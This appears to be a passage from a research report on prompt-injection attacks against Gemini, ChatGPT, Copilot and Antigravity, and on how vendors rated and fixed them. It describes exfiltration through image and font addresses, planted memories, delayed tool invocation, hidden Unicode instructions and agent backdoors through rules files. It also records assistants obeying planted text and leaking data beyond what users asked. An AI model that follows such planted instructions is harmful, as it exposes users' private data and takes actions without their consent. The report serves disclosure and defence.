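Nassi and colleagues list 14 scenarios but describe new demonstrations of only 11. They took the disinformation case from Rehberger's earlier work and inferred from their other results that phishing and a self-spreading worm would be possible. They rated the risks as follows.

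| Risk | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Critical | Stealing emails, streaming video of the user, opening windows, spreading a worm |
| Very high | Stealing meeting details, phishing |
| High | Abusive messages, turning on a boiler, switching lights, locating the user |
| Medium | Spam, deleting or adding events, downloading a file |
| Low | Disinformation |

Ten of the 14, or about 71 percent, are high or worse. The paper gives the figure as 73 percent.

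The ratings combine impact with likelihood, using a method adapted from a cybersecurity standard for cars. Impact is the worst of four kinds of harm: financial, operational, safety and privacy. Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, covering the attacker's equipment, expertise, opportunity, knowledge and preparation time, and how much the victim has to do. By the paper's description, a typical attack scores 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 2, which averages 2.5. An average of 2.4 or higher counts as "very likely."

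None of the six scores measures how often Gemini follows the planted text, and the paper gives no success rates. "Very likely" therefore means that an attack is easy to attempt, not that it usually works. The same ten attacks would still be rated high or worse if every attack were one step less likely, so those ratings don't depend on the exact average.

Nassi and colleagues call their method "1/2-click" because the victim has to ask the assistant about meetings or mail, which most people check several times a day. The attack also depends on the victim's calendar settings. Google Calendar can add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user responds. A stranger would have trouble with the stricter settings, but a colleague or former partner might not.

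The researchers reported their findings to Google on February 22, 2025. Google asked for 90 days, met them by video on March 6 and supplied a statement for the paper on June 26. It said that it had accelerated work already in progress and had deployed several defenses before the paper came out in August:

- explicit approval for risky actions involving Workspace data, other apps or home devices
- better detection and removal of suspicious links
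- classifiers that filter out planted instructions

In its statement, Google calls the scenarios "theoretical," although the researchers had recorded the attacks on video. It also thanks the researchers for helping it shut down a new kind of attack. Google says it reran the original prompts with many variations to check the defenses.

Nassi and colleagues also give lower risk ratings for an assistant protected by defenses they propose themselves. These ratings are estimates and do not measure Google's repairs. The researchers assumed that an attacker facing these defenses would need a cluster of specialized processors, doctoral-level expertise, inside knowledge and months of preparation. The average of the six likelihood scores then falls to 7/6, or about 1.17, just below the cutoff of 1.2 for "unlikely." One more point on any score would return the six worst risks to high. The assumptions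 also look optimistic, since Aim got past Microsoft's classifier by rewording an email.

### Two leaks through ChatGPT's web previews in 2026

In the second half of 2026, two groups found leaks in ChatGPT's HTML previews, which display small interactive web pages inside the assistant. The security company Check Point used the previews to get around Lockdown Mode, which is supposed to keep ChatGPT from sending live requests to the web. Capstone Technologies Group's *ChatGPT Lockdown Mode Bypass Exfiltrates Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) describes a zero-click leak in the desktop app, in which a pop-up window escaped the preview's closed environment and sent chat data to an attacker.

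OpenAI fixed the flaw on September 18, 2026. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) and TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* covered it in November.

The second leak is a useful comparison because it required one click and did not use prompt injection. The company Parameter Labs found that a link to a shared chat could run an attacker's code in the victim's ChatGPT session. Willison (2026) explains in *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts* that a preview could send messages to an on-screen math keyboard in the surrounding page, which inserted them without proper checks. OpenAI's CSP allowed scripts from YouTube, and a YouTube service would return the attacker's code as a script. The code could then read private data and send it out in an image address.

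Parameter Labs reported the flaw on October 18. OpenAI confirmed it and raised its severity to critical on October 21, then fixed it on October 26, according to *ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання* (2026) from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. OpenAI paid $5,000, which Willison called "a bit cheap" for such a serious flaw. OpenAI raised its security rewards the following month.

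OpenAI took eight days, far fewer than the 81 it took to deal with ZombieAgent. The flaw let an attacker take over accounts, which was a strong reason to hurry, and engineers could repair it by making the keyboard reject messages from previews. With ZombieAgent, they had the harder task of deciding which addresses an agent should open at all. OpenAI may also have become faster in the year between the two reports.

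### Replies, ratings and rewards

Some published records contain much more detail about the vendors' decisions than others. "Not stated" means the information does not appear in the researchers' accounts or the press coverage named above.

| Attack | First response | Vendor's severity | Reward | Fix | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar invitations (Google) | Asked for 90 days | Not stated | Not stated | Before publication | August 2025 |
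| Gemini browsing tool (Google) | "Abuse Risk" after one day | S2 | Paid, amount not stated | June 18, 2025 | Not stated |
| GeminiJack (Google) | Receipt confirmed in August 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | By November 2025 | December 8, 2025 |
| AgentFlayer (OpenAI) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Fixed, date not stated | By September 2025 |
| ShadowLeak (OpenAI) | Bugcrowd forwarded it after one day | Not stated | Not stated | Early August 2025 | September 18, 2025 |
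| ZombieAgent (OpenAI) | Bugcrowd asked for details the same day | Not stated | Not stated | December 16, 2025 | January 8, 2026 |
| Lockdown Mode bypass (OpenAI) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | September 18, 2026 | November 2026 |
| Shared-chat takeover (OpenAI) | Confirmed within three days | Critical | $5,000 | October 26, 2026 | By October 31, 2026 |

Neither the researchers' accounts of the 2025 attacks nor the two news reports on GeminiJack give a CVE. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* for its agent platform had no GeminiJack entry in September 2026, but they cover only that platform, so Google could have recorded the flaw elsewhere.

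ShadowLeak and EchoLeak both stole private mail after an employee's routine request. Microsoft publicly rated EchoLeak critical. The public record on ShadowLeak shows only that OpenAI accepted it as a vulnerability and resolved it, so it is impossible to tell whether OpenAI considered it as serious as Microsoft considered EchoLeak.

### Closing one exit or limiting what the assistant may do

OpenAI's rule against changing web addresses blocked one way of putting data into a request, and it failed once the attacker supplied ready-made addresses. Google's approval prompts, by contrast, apply to an action however the attacker words the email. If Gemini asks a user whether to open her bedroom window while she is reading her calendar, she will probably say no.

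She would find it harder to judge a leak. If the assistant asked her to approve a visit to a personnel website at an address ending in "QnVkZ2V0IHJldmlldw==", she wouldn't be told that this was the encoded title of her meeting. OpenAI's warning for unverified links is better because it says the link may contain information from the conversation, but she still has to decide whether it does. ZombieAgent would be easier for her to catch, since spelling out "budget review" would produce a dozen strange requests in a row.

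Frequent approval prompts would also defeat the purpose of some products. Deep Research may work for half an hour without supervision, and few people would use it if they had to approve every page. An attacker may also be able to switch the prompts off. The Decoder reports that in 2026 Zenity demonstrated a tampered ChatGPT link that, with one click, created a new agent in the victim's account and set its permissions to "Never ask." The agent could use services the victim had already connected, so no new request for access appeared.

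Vendors can instead forbid dangerous combinations of abilities. OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from saving or reading memories in a chat where it had already used connectors, which should have kept a planted email away from the user's memory. But Radware found that ChatGPT could still read its memory first and then use connectors. A file the user shared could also change the memory.

Nassi and colleagues propose a stricter version: once an assistant has read outside material, it cannot start another agent or app without the user's approval. This rule would have stopped the window and Zoom attacks if it still applied when the user said "thanks" a turn later. It would also interrupt ordinary requests, such as asking Gemini to read an invitation and open the agenda linked in it.

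Google has since added a check that doesn't rely on the user. Its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, which companies use to build agents, can compare each action with the user's intent and with plain-language rules before the action runs. UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise* credits the design to Eugene Bagdasarian, a computer scientist at the university, and Lillian Tsai.

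Such a check should work well when the user's request is narrow. If Dana asks for a summary of her mail, the agent has no reason to visit an unknown website. ShadowLeak would be harder to catch because the user had asked for research, which involves opening unfamiliar websites. The check would have to detect that one address among many contained an employee's name in encoded form. Restricting how data can leave is more useful in that case, and only the vendor can impose that restriction when the leak comes from its own servers.

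## Is a planted memory treated as a security flaw?

OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have all fixed leaks that involved an assistant's memory, but they disagreed about whether getting a stranger's text into memory is itself a security flaw. OpenAI closed a report of this as a safety issue in 2024, and Google rated it low in both likelihood and impact. Microsoft fixed it in December 2025, three months before fixing the leak that the same researcher had combined with it.

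### How a stranger's sentence becomes a saved note

When an assistant saves a memory, the app stores a note and the language model itself does not change. Rehberger's *ChatGPT: Hacking Memories with Prompt Injection* (Embrace The Red) describes how ChatGPT writes and reloads these notes. When a user asks ChatGPT to remember that she likes cookies, the model calls a tool named "bio," the app saves the note, and "Memory updated" appears with the answer. In later chats, the app puts the note at the end of the system prompt, after the developer's standing instructions. OpenAI introduced the feature in February 2024 and extended it to free and most paid accounts that September, according to The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024).

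The model chooses when to call the memory tool, so if a document contains a request to remember something, the model may follow it as though it came from the user. Saving the text probably also gives it more authority. In the first chat, the text is outside material, which developers train models to distrust, but in later chats it appears next to the developer's own instructions.

Rehberger tried three ways of getting text into ChatGPT's memory. A Google Doc that the user mentioned in a chat and an uploaded image both worked. A web page failed at first because ChatGPT read it but refused to save anything. He then made the page ask for a picture as well as a memory, and ChatGPT did both at least two or three times. A fixed rule against saving memories after reading a web page would have blocked every attempt, so OpenAI was probably relying on the model to refuse. Rehberger could also plant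 dozens of memories at once or erase all the user's real ones.

A planted memory can record a false fact, such as the wrong age, or steer later answers. In one test, Varonis told Copilot that a known software vulnerability posed no risk, which could lead a user to leave it unpatched. The worst kind makes the assistant send out data from one conversation after another. Blocking the ways data can leave prevents this theft, but not false facts or steered answers.

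### OpenAI closed the first report and fixed the second

In May 2024, Rehberger told OpenAI that outside text could write to ChatGPT's memory. OpenAI closed the report as a "Model Safety Issue" and did not consider it a security vulnerability. Its bug bounty already excluded such issues.

Rehberger objected that the attack "clearly impacts integrity." In computer security, integrity means that nobody can change data without permission, and this attack let a stranger add to or delete from the user's profile.

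He returned in June with an attack he called SpAIware, described in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. When a user of ChatGPT's Mac app visited a hostile website through the assistant, the site planted an instruction in ChatGPT's memory. It made ChatGPT add an image, which could be invisible, to its answers and put the conversation in the image's address. From then on, the app sent the attacker whatever the user typed and ChatGPT replied, including in new chats.

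The leak worked because the Mac app did not use url_safe, the check on image addresses that OpenAI already used in the web app. If the two apps shared the account's memories, a memory planted through the web app could have been harmless there but started leaking data when the user opened the Mac app.

OpenAI fixed the Mac app in September 2024, about three months after the second report. Rehberger found that the fix stopped the images, but a website or document could still store any memory an attacker wanted. CyberGuy's *How a researcher hacked ChatGPT's memory to expose a major security flaw* quotes a statement in which OpenAI called prompt injection "an area of ongoing research" and said it counters new techniques through the model's training or defenses in the app.

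Both reports involved the same kind of unwanted write, so OpenAI probably treated them differently because of the leak. There was a practical case for handling the leak and the write separately, because OpenAI could stop the leak by adding an existing check to another app, while nobody knew how to make a model reliably ignore planted requests. But OpenAI could have prevented unwanted writes without solving prompt injection, by asking the user before saving anything that came from a document, much as Rehberger had recommended after the first report.

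Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* describes another way to plant a memory. By late 2024, ChatGPT passed web pages to a second model, SearchGPT, which had no access to the user's memories. Tenable showed that a comment under a news article could make SearchGPT include instructions in its reply. ChatGPT then followed them and saved a memory that could leak the user's other memories.

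OpenAI referred Tenable to Bugcrowd three times, although Tenable said it couldn't use that platform. An OpenAI staff member then confirmed that Tenable had written to the right address. Tenable sent the full report on December 30, 2024, and asked for a status update six times, the last on March 16, 2025. Its advisory lists no answer to those requests and no fix. In November 2025, Tenable still included persistence among seven vulnerabilities and attack techniques it had found in ChatGPT.

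OpenAI later barred ChatGPT from saving memories in a chat where it had already used a connector. This is an ordinary security rule, even if OpenAI still thought of planted memories as a safety issue.

### Google and the instruction that waits for a reply

Google's assistant Gemini, then called Bard, already had a rule against this kind of misuse when Rehberger tested it in November 2023. Embrace The Red's *Google Gemini* explains that after Gemini read a hostile text, it would run a flight search but would not open the user's mail or files. The block lasted only for the turn of conversation in which Gemini read the text, so Rehberger planted an instruction to open a private document at the user's next request, and Gemini followed it. He reported this to Google that month, and Google confirmed that it was tracking the issue.

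He calls the method delayed tool invocation. In December 2024 he reported that it also worked on Gemini's memory, which Google then offered only to paying subscribers. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* describes the steps:

1. The user uploads a document about Albert Einstein and asks for a summary.
2. Hidden text in the document makes Gemini end the summary with an instruction to save certain facts if the user says "yes," "sure" or "no." Gemini then offers to say more about Einstein.
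3. The user answers the question.
4. Gemini treats the answer as permission and saves the facts. In the demonstration, it saved that the user was 102 years old and believed the earth was flat.

The delay gets the instruction past a rule that checks only the current turn. When the user replies, no new outside text has arrived, and the instruction is already part of Gemini's own answer. Gemini saves the memory even if the user declines the offer, so the reply doesn't show what the user wants it to remember.

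Google assessed the report as an abuse risk with low likelihood and low impact, and left its product team to decide whether to fix it. Rehberger published the attack in February 2025, according to OECD's *Hackers Exploit Prompt Injection to Corrupt Google Gemini's Memory* (2025). Fudzilla reports that Google told Ars Technica the likelihood was low because the attacker had to trick the user into summarizing a malicious document and then triggering the planted text.

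Persuading someone to upload the document is a real obstacle. Getting them to reply is hardly an obstacle, because people often answer an assistant's question, and either answer works. Rehberger called it a social engineering attack, but he thought getting the user to continue the conversation was probably not difficult. He accepted that such attacks might be infrequent but argued that the effect on an individual could still be significant.

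Google had a better case for calling the impact low. The demonstration changed a few saved facts and stole no data, and Gemini displayed a notice with a link to the saved information. Google also disagreed with Rehberger less than OpenAI had, because it accepted that planting a memory was a kind of abuse and disputed only how serious it was. Its AI bounty program later included a reward for context manipulation.

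Google acted when an attack could leak saved information. On April 4, 2025, Tenable reported that Gemini would follow an attacker's prompt in the user's search history. In one test, the user typed "Hello" and Gemini answered with a "Click here" link. Such a link could send the user's name, location and past activities to another site. Google replaced the vulnerable model with an earlier one. On April 16, Tenable reported that Gemini's browsing tool could also leak saved information, and Google blocked that leak too.

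The search-history attack did not need a planted memory. The hostile text could stay in the search history and affect Gemini whenever it read that history, so asking users to approve new memories would not have prevented the attack.

### Microsoft stopped the writes before the leak

Rehberger sent Microsoft five reports over a few weeks, beginning in October 2025, about Microsoft 365 Copilot and the consumer Copilot, both of which are covered in Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*. A document could make Microsoft 365 Copilot save false facts or standing instructions, including one to answer English questions in Chinese. Microsoft had turned memory on by default for its business customers. Copilot did show "Memory updated" in small type under the user's message.

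The leak came through a feature that let Copilot write a small web page and show a preview of it. Microsoft removed ordinary images from these previews, and its content security policy limited which sites the browser could load other images from. The policy was looser for fonts, which a browser also downloads from web addresses. Rehberger had Copilot put private data in the address of a font on his server. In one test, a user with a hostile Word document open typed only "hi there," and Copilot found an email and sent out its contents.

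The previews did not normally open by themselves, but planted text could make Copilot open one. Rehberger got the leak to work in Word on the desktop, Word on the web and Excel. The sites that hosted Copilot had different content security policies, so they were not all equally protected.

He then combined the leak with memory. His document looked like a biography of Einstein, and after summarizing it Copilot asked whether the information was helpful. Answering either "yes" or "no" made Copilot save an instruction to leak any password or code the user later typed. The instruction did nothing until then, so the user would have had little reason to check the memory list.

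Microsoft told Rehberger that it had fixed this combined attack, and the memory writes in consumer Copilot, on December 6, 2025. It awarded a bounty for the leak on December 17 and fixed the leak on March 5, 2026, 140 days after he reported it. OpenAI, by contrast, had fixed the leak but not the memory writes.

Rehberger thinks the memory fix is mostly more training for the model and filters on what it reads. That would make planted memories less likely to work but would not prevent them entirely.

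The memory fix may still have prevented ongoing data theft. In late 2025 Microsoft gave Copilot in its Edge browser a tool for opening web addresses. Rehberger used it to send his server everything Copilot had saved about a user. He doesn't know whether memory writes still worked when Microsoft added the tool. If Microsoft had already stopped them, an attacker could take the saved facts once but could not plant an instruction to keep taking new ones.

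### Which Copilot did CoSnitch affect?

In December 2025, Varonis reported a set of three flaws that it calls CoSnitch. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes them separately:

- A link to Copilot could contain a prompt that ran as soon as the victim clicked.
- The prompt could make Copilot collect data from connected services, such as Gmail, and send it out by requesting a web address.
- A web page could write to Copilot's memory when the user asked for a summary of it.

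When the user made an ordinary request, hidden text on the page added an instruction to memory while the assistant returned a normal-looking summary. This attack did not need the hostile link, but an attacker could also use the link to write to memory because its prompt had the same powers as the user's own.

Rehberger tested the consumer Copilot with an uploaded file, and Microsoft told him on December 6 that it had fixed those memory writes. Varonis, which tested web pages, gives only the month of its report. Either it ran its tests before the fix, or the fix did not cover web pages.

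Microsoft completed the fix on August 18, 2026, about eight months after the report. WinFuture's *Microsoft Copilot verrät Hackern selbst eine eigene Schwachstelle* (2026) says Microsoft had first stopped links from entering prompts directly. Fame Systems dates a partial fix to February, but neither Microsoft's advisory nor Varonis confirms this. TechRadar notes that Microsoft has not explained how it made the final fix, so it is unclear whether Copilot now blocks all such memory writes or only more of them.

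CoSnitch affected the consumer version of Copilot, which Microsoft's advisory settles by listing only "Copilot Web". Varonis also says the flaw was in Copilot Personal, and Sri Lanka CERT's *Microsoft Copilot Personal One-Click Data Exfiltration Vulnerability (CoSnitch)* limits it to the consumer service and personal Microsoft accounts. However, an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) names both Copilot Personal and Microsoft 365 Copilot.

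The confusion may come from Varonis, which says CoSnitch takes data "from enterprises" and discusses its own earlier attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in the same article. Company data could still have been at risk if an employee had connected a work account to the consumer Copilot.

### What the two CVEs cover

Rehberger uses one identifier, CVE-2026-24299, for the whole Copirate 365 set. Microsoft's official record, published on March 19, 2026, is narrower. It names only Microsoft 365 Copilot and describes a flaw that lets an attacker "disclose information over a network." Microsoft rates the effect on confidentiality as high and on integrity as none. That integrity rating would be strange for a planted memory, which changes stored data, so the CVE appears to cover only the leak.

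Microsoft's advisory for CoSnitch, CVE-2026-24301, is harder to interpret. It lists the impact as "Information Disclosure" and does not mention memory. OpenCVE's *Microsoft Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) also describes information disclosure. But Microsoft rated the effect on integrity as high, which would fit a memory write.

The CVE certainly covers the leak and may cover the memory write. The integrity rating is only weak evidence that it covers the write, because a prompt that runs with the user's permissions could change other data too. Microsoft also rated the effect on availability as high, though Varonis did not demonstrate an outage. The advisory credits three people, one from Varonis, one from Microsoft and one with no stated employer. Their findings may have overlapped in only part of the chain, such as the link that ran a prompt.

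| Case | Unwanted memory write | Data leak | CVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ChatGPT memory report, May 2024 | Closed as a model safety issue | Not part of the report | None stated |
| SpAIware, June 2024 | Still possible after the fix | Fixed in September 2024 | None stated |
| Gemini, December 2024 | Rated low likelihood and low impact | Not part of the report | None stated |
| Copirate 365, October 2025 | Fixed in December 2025 | Fixed on March 5, 2026 | Leak only |
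| CoSnitch, December 2025 | Fixed by August 18, 2026, according to Varonis | Fixed by August 18, 2026 | Leak, possibly also the write |

A company that relied on these CVEs would therefore learn that Copilot had leaked data, but not that a stranger's instructions might still be in some employees' Copilot memory. A fix that blocks new writes to memory does not necessarily remove old ones, and Microsoft does not tell users to check their saved memories in either its advisory for CoSnitch or its CVE record for Copirate 365.

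### Is it enough that the user can delete a memory?

The main reason to treat a planted memory as bad content rather than a security flaw is that the user can undo it. Notebookcheck's *Microsoft Copilot revealed its own flaw, one link read your inbox* (2026) explains that Copilot lists every saved entry, that users can delete entries one at a time or all at once, and that an entry that does not belong "tends to stand out." ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot also displayed notices when they saved something. Assistants also make mistakes without planted memories, so a careful user should already be checking important answers.

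This defense works well against the memories in Rehberger's demonstrations, because most people would notice if an assistant recorded their age as 102. But an attacker can word a memory to look like a preference. People would be less likely to question a note that they prefer short summaries of security warnings or, in Dana's case, that she likes every summary to end with a certain picture.

How long the memory lasts also matters. Suppose Dana has a 2 percent chance of noticing the planted note in any one conversation. She will need 50 conversations on average to find it, and she has a 36 percent chance of still not having noticed it after 50.

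Google's low-likelihood rating looks less reassuring when one planted memory can affect many conversations. If an email plants a memory only once in a hundred tries, but that memory then affects 50 conversations, each try affects half a conversation on average. That is the same average as an email that works half the time but can affect only one conversation.

The harm from a planted memory depends on what it makes the assistant do, as well as how many conversations it affects. Google's low-impact rating would be fair for a memory that makes an assistant use the wrong nickname in 50 conversations, which is a nuisance, but a memory that leaks a password in each of them would be a serious breach. Persistence alone therefore doesn't justify a high rating for every planted memory.

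Deleting a memory also offers only limited protection. Dana can remove the note, but she cannot get back data already sent because of it. In Rehberger's tests, planted text could delete memories as well as add them, which would let an attacker remove evidence of the attack. A company's security staff may have no way to search many accounts for planted notes. According to Microsoft's documentation as of April 2026, memory actions in Microsoft 365 Copilot left no entries in its audit logs.

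Varonis adds that a planted memory survives the usual responses to a break-in, such as changing the password or replacing the device. This is a real problem for companies, because the memory belongs to the account and the attacker no longer needs access to that account. Varonis overstates the problem when it describes the memory as "persisting forever," since it also explains that the user can delete it. It sells products that monitor how AI assistants use data, so it has a commercial reason to stress what ordinary security tools miss.

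Fixing only the leaks, as OpenAI did in 2024, is also weak because a saved instruction can remain after the conditions under which a vendor judged it harmless have changed. OpenAI, for example, released new Mac and Android apps without url_safe. A memory that could not leak data in one app might do so in another, or after the vendor added a feature such as Copilot's web-page previews. The risk is limited because the attacker would have to guess the future leak route when writing the memory, but image links were easy to guess.

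When an outsider causes the assistant to save a memory, "security issue" is the better label because the attacker has changed data in someone else's account, even if the assistant never reveals anything. The safety label would make more sense if the model had misunderstood the user and saved the wrong fact.

OpenAI excludes safety issues on the grounds that engineers cannot fix them directly, but that reason also fits memory poorly. Rehberger proposes that an assistant save a memory automatically only if the user's own message clearly asks for it. Otherwise, it should suggest the memory and wait for approval. The app would have to enforce this rule outside the model, because planted text could otherwise get the model to ignore it. A "yes" to an unrelated question, such as one about Einstein, could not count as approval.

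Approval prompts work better for memories than for web addresses, because an assistant saves memories much less often than it opens web pages, and a memory is usually a plain sentence that the user can understand. Dana would know that she had never asked for a picture at the end of every summary.

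## On what grounds have vendors closed reports, and what made them reconsider?

Vendors have closed reports because the attack crossed no security boundary, because they already knew about the behavior or intended it, or because the attacker would also have to deceive the user. Microsoft has also fixed a leak without paying a bounty because the product was outside its bounty program. In the two clearest reversals, by Microsoft in 2024 and OpenAI in 2026, the researchers had shown private data reaching an attacker. Microsoft reversed its decision when it received that evidence, while OpenAI did so only after its own staff saw it.

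Vendors decide separately whether a reported behavior is a vulnerability, whether to change it and whether to pay for the report, so a headline that a vendor "rejected" a report could refer to any of these decisions.

### Attacks that affect only the person who runs them

Around January 2026, the cybersecurity engineer John Russell publicly disputed Microsoft's handling of four findings about Copilot. According to the technology company TecnetOne, Russell got Copilot to reveal its system prompt, both directly and through indirect injection. He also got a forbidden type of file past the upload filter by encoding it as plain text, which Copilot could then decode, and ran commands in the closed Linux environment where Copilot executes code. The security blog HackingPassion quotes Microsoft as saying it closed the cases because they "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities."

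Microsoft checked the reports against its bug bar. According to TecnetOne, Microsoft found that the behavior crossed no defined security boundary, affected only the user's own session and gave nobody unauthorized data or extra privileges.

A security boundary is a line that a system enforces between people or programs with different rights, such as the line between a user's mailbox and a stranger. A user who tricks her assistant into showing her what is in her own session doesn't cross one. If Microsoft didn't require a report to show that a boundary was crossed, it would have to treat every odd answer as a security problem. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, applies a similar test to its own Copilot, accepting reports of prompt injection only when there is a concrete security impact, such as exposing data from someone else's code repository or acting without a required confirmation.

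Microsoft's answer fits the system-prompt findings, which its rules explicitly exclude. According to TecnetOne, OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, similarly considers a revealed prompt dangerous only if it contains sensitive data or the developer relies on it to enforce rules. Attackers can often work out those rules from the assistant's answers without seeing the prompt.

The answer also fits the Linux commands, because Copilot's closed environment exists to run code. The security company Eye Security went further and gained root access (full administrator rights) inside Copilot's container. It found no interesting files and no way out of the container, and wrote that it had gained "absolutely nothing." Microsoft still fixed the flaw, rated it moderate, and credited the finders but didn't pay them. The two decisions are consistent if Microsoft intended users to run code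 there but not to become administrators. The fix also shows that Microsoft sometimes repairs flaws it rates moderate, although it usually closes such cases.

The upload filter is harder to judge because the answer depends on whom it protects. If it protects Dana from a harmful file, she harms only herself by bypassing it. If her employer relies on it to keep certain files away from Copilot, she had no right to bypass it, even though everything happened in her own session.

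Russell's indirect injection deserves more attention than the direct one because a stranger could have written the injected text. Copilot would still have shown the system prompt only to the user. Microsoft's reason therefore holds for the effect Russell demonstrated, but it would no longer hold if someone found a way to send the answer to an outsider.

### Known issues and "intended behavior" in Antigravity

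Google released Antigravity, a coding tool whose AI agent edits files and runs commands, on November 18, 2025. It was based on licensed code from an existing tool, Windsurf. Rehberger had reported leaks in Windsurf that May, and Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* describes how he found them again in Google's version. Text planted in a source file could make the agent read a developer's stored passwords and send them out by loading an image or opening a web address.

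Researchers began reporting such problems on launch day, and Google then published a page of known issues, saying it was working on fixes. Willison (2025), in *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, quotes P1njc70r, a researcher who had reported the image leak, as saying that Google knew about the issue and "flagged my report as intended behavior."

Vendors have good reasons to close a report of a known problem. Google's engineers learn little from a tenth report of the same leak. Google's 2023 criteria already excluded known issues from rewards. A public list of known problems also saves researchers time and warns users.

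But "intended behavior" is the wrong name for a flaw that engineers are trying to remove. According to *Forced Descent* (2025), by the AI security company Mindgard, Google gave Mindgard's report of a different Antigravity flaw the status "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)." Google said it would not track the report as a security bug because it already knew about the issue. A researcher who read only the status would conclude that Google planned no repair, even though the linked page of known issues said that repairs were under way.

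The flaw Mindgard reported was also not clearly on the list. A hostile coding project could include a rules file that made the agent replace one of Antigravity's own configuration files. The user only had to open the project, mark it as trusted and send the agent any message, such as "hi." From then on, Antigravity ran the attacker's command every time it started, even if the user opened no project or had uninstalled and reinstalled the program.

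Google's list had an entry for running commands through prompt injection, but it applied only when the user had let the agent run some commands without approval. In the entry, Google asked researchers to report attacks that worked with that setting off. Mindgard's attack did, so Google had closed the kind of report it had asked for.

It would be a weak defense for Google to argue that the user had chosen to trust the project, because Mindgard found that the agent never finished loading in a project the user did not trust. Developers often open other people's code to find out whether it is any good.

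Google closed the report on November 21 and reopened it the same day after Mindgard objected. On November 25, Google broadened its known-issues entry on data leaks to include routes other than Markdown. Mindgard fairly complained that Google had not told it about the change. Even the new wording covered only leaks, so it did not justify closing a report about a permanent backdoor. Mindgard published its findings, also on November 25. Google then said it had filed a bug with the product team, which would decide whether a fix was needed. It added that the flaw did not initially seem severe enough for a reward.

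The list may also have discouraged a useful report. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* describes how a planted web page made the agent collect passwords and send them out through Antigravity's built-in browser. The browser could open only approved sites, but the sites Google approved by default included a public service that lets anyone record the requests sent to an address. PromptArmor did not report the leak because Google had indicated that it already knew about such risks.

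According to the text that Mindgard reproduced, however, the known issues did not cover the browser agent. Google might therefore have accepted a report from PromptArmor, and the fix, removing one site from a list, would have been easy. Willison, however, described leaks through the browser agent as known issues. If experienced researchers disagreed about what the page covered, others probably didn't report what they found either.

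When a vendor calls an issue known, users also don't learn when it will be fixed. In *Faking the Pipeline*, Odson and Morris (2026) demonstrated a leak through an Antigravity image almost seven months after launch and observed that vendors had started to classify this pattern as expected behavior.

Google handled another Antigravity flaw very differently. Pillar Security, an AI security company, found a way to run an attacker's code even in Secure Mode, a setting meant for cautious users. CyberScoop reports that Pillar told Google on January 6, 2026, and that Google patched the flaw on February 28 and paid a bounty. Pillar had broken a protection that Google promised by offering Secure Mode. Mindgard's attack had also worked under Antigravity's strictest settings, which makes Google's first response to Mindgard harder to explain.

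### When the user still has to be deceived

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes "tag" characters that correspond to English letters. They are invisible on screen, but some language models read them as text. Security researchers call hiding instructions in these characters "ASCII smuggling", after an older character standard.

The security company FireTail used the method on Gemini. *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, by FireTail researcher vict0ni, describes a calendar invitation with the visible title "Meeting," which Gemini read as "Meeting. It is optional." In further tests, hidden text replaced the organizer's name, the description and the meeting link in Gemini's account of the event. The victim did not have to accept the invitation for the attack to work.

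FireTail reported an attack on Gemini to Google on September 18, 2025, and received a "no action" response, according to Cyber Security News. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* quotes Google as saying that the attack "can only result in social engineering" (tricking a person into doing something harmful). Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (2025) took this to mean that the user is responsible. Google had decided that the behavior was not a security bug and that it would not change it.

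Google's reasoning has some merit. Anyone can write a lie openly in an invitation, and Dana still has to act on it before she loses anything. A company cannot treat every false statement that reaches its users as a flaw in its software.

Still, Gemini makes this lie more believable. If Dana opened the event herself, she would see the real organizer, but Gemini names someone else as the organizer and she sees no sign of tampering. The attacker can also invite every employee and needs to fool only one.

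Elsewhere, Google accepts some responsibility for preventing deception. It says Gemini replaces an unsafe link in an email summary with the words "suspicious link removed," though such a link usually harms only people who click on it. Infopackets' *Google Dismisses 'ASCII Smuggling' Attack in Gemini* reports that FireTail's chief executive, Jeremy Snider, made the more general point that reducing social engineering does make users safer.

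The weakest part of Google's reply is the word "only". It may have been accurate for the invitations FireTail demonstrated, but the same hidden characters can do more when Gemini has tools. Two months later, Rehberger hid instructions in a source file, and Antigravity, running on Gemini, followed them and ran a command. The attack didn't require anyone to believe a false statement, and a developer who reviewed the file beforehand would have seen nothing wrong. FireTail had also warned that hidden commands in an email could make Gemini search the user's mailbox for sensitive information, although an attacker would still have needed a way to get the results out.

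The weakness would have been fairly simple to fix, because software can delete the tag characters before the model reads them. The filter would need an exception for the few emoji that use these characters legitimately, such as the Scottish flag, but that is a small inconvenience compared with letting strangers write text that users cannot see. FireTail found that ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude already handled the characters safely, while Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek did not. Rehberger says he first reported the weakness to Google when Gemini was still called Bard. He also says every product built on Gemini has it unless its developers add their own filter.

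### A leak that Microsoft fixed but did not pay for

Researcher Adam Logue found a one-click data leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot that used Mermaid, a text notation for diagrams. According to daily.dev's summary, instructions in an Excel file made Copilot fetch recent emails, encode them and put them in a link behind a fake login button in a diagram. Clicking the button sent the emails to the attacker.

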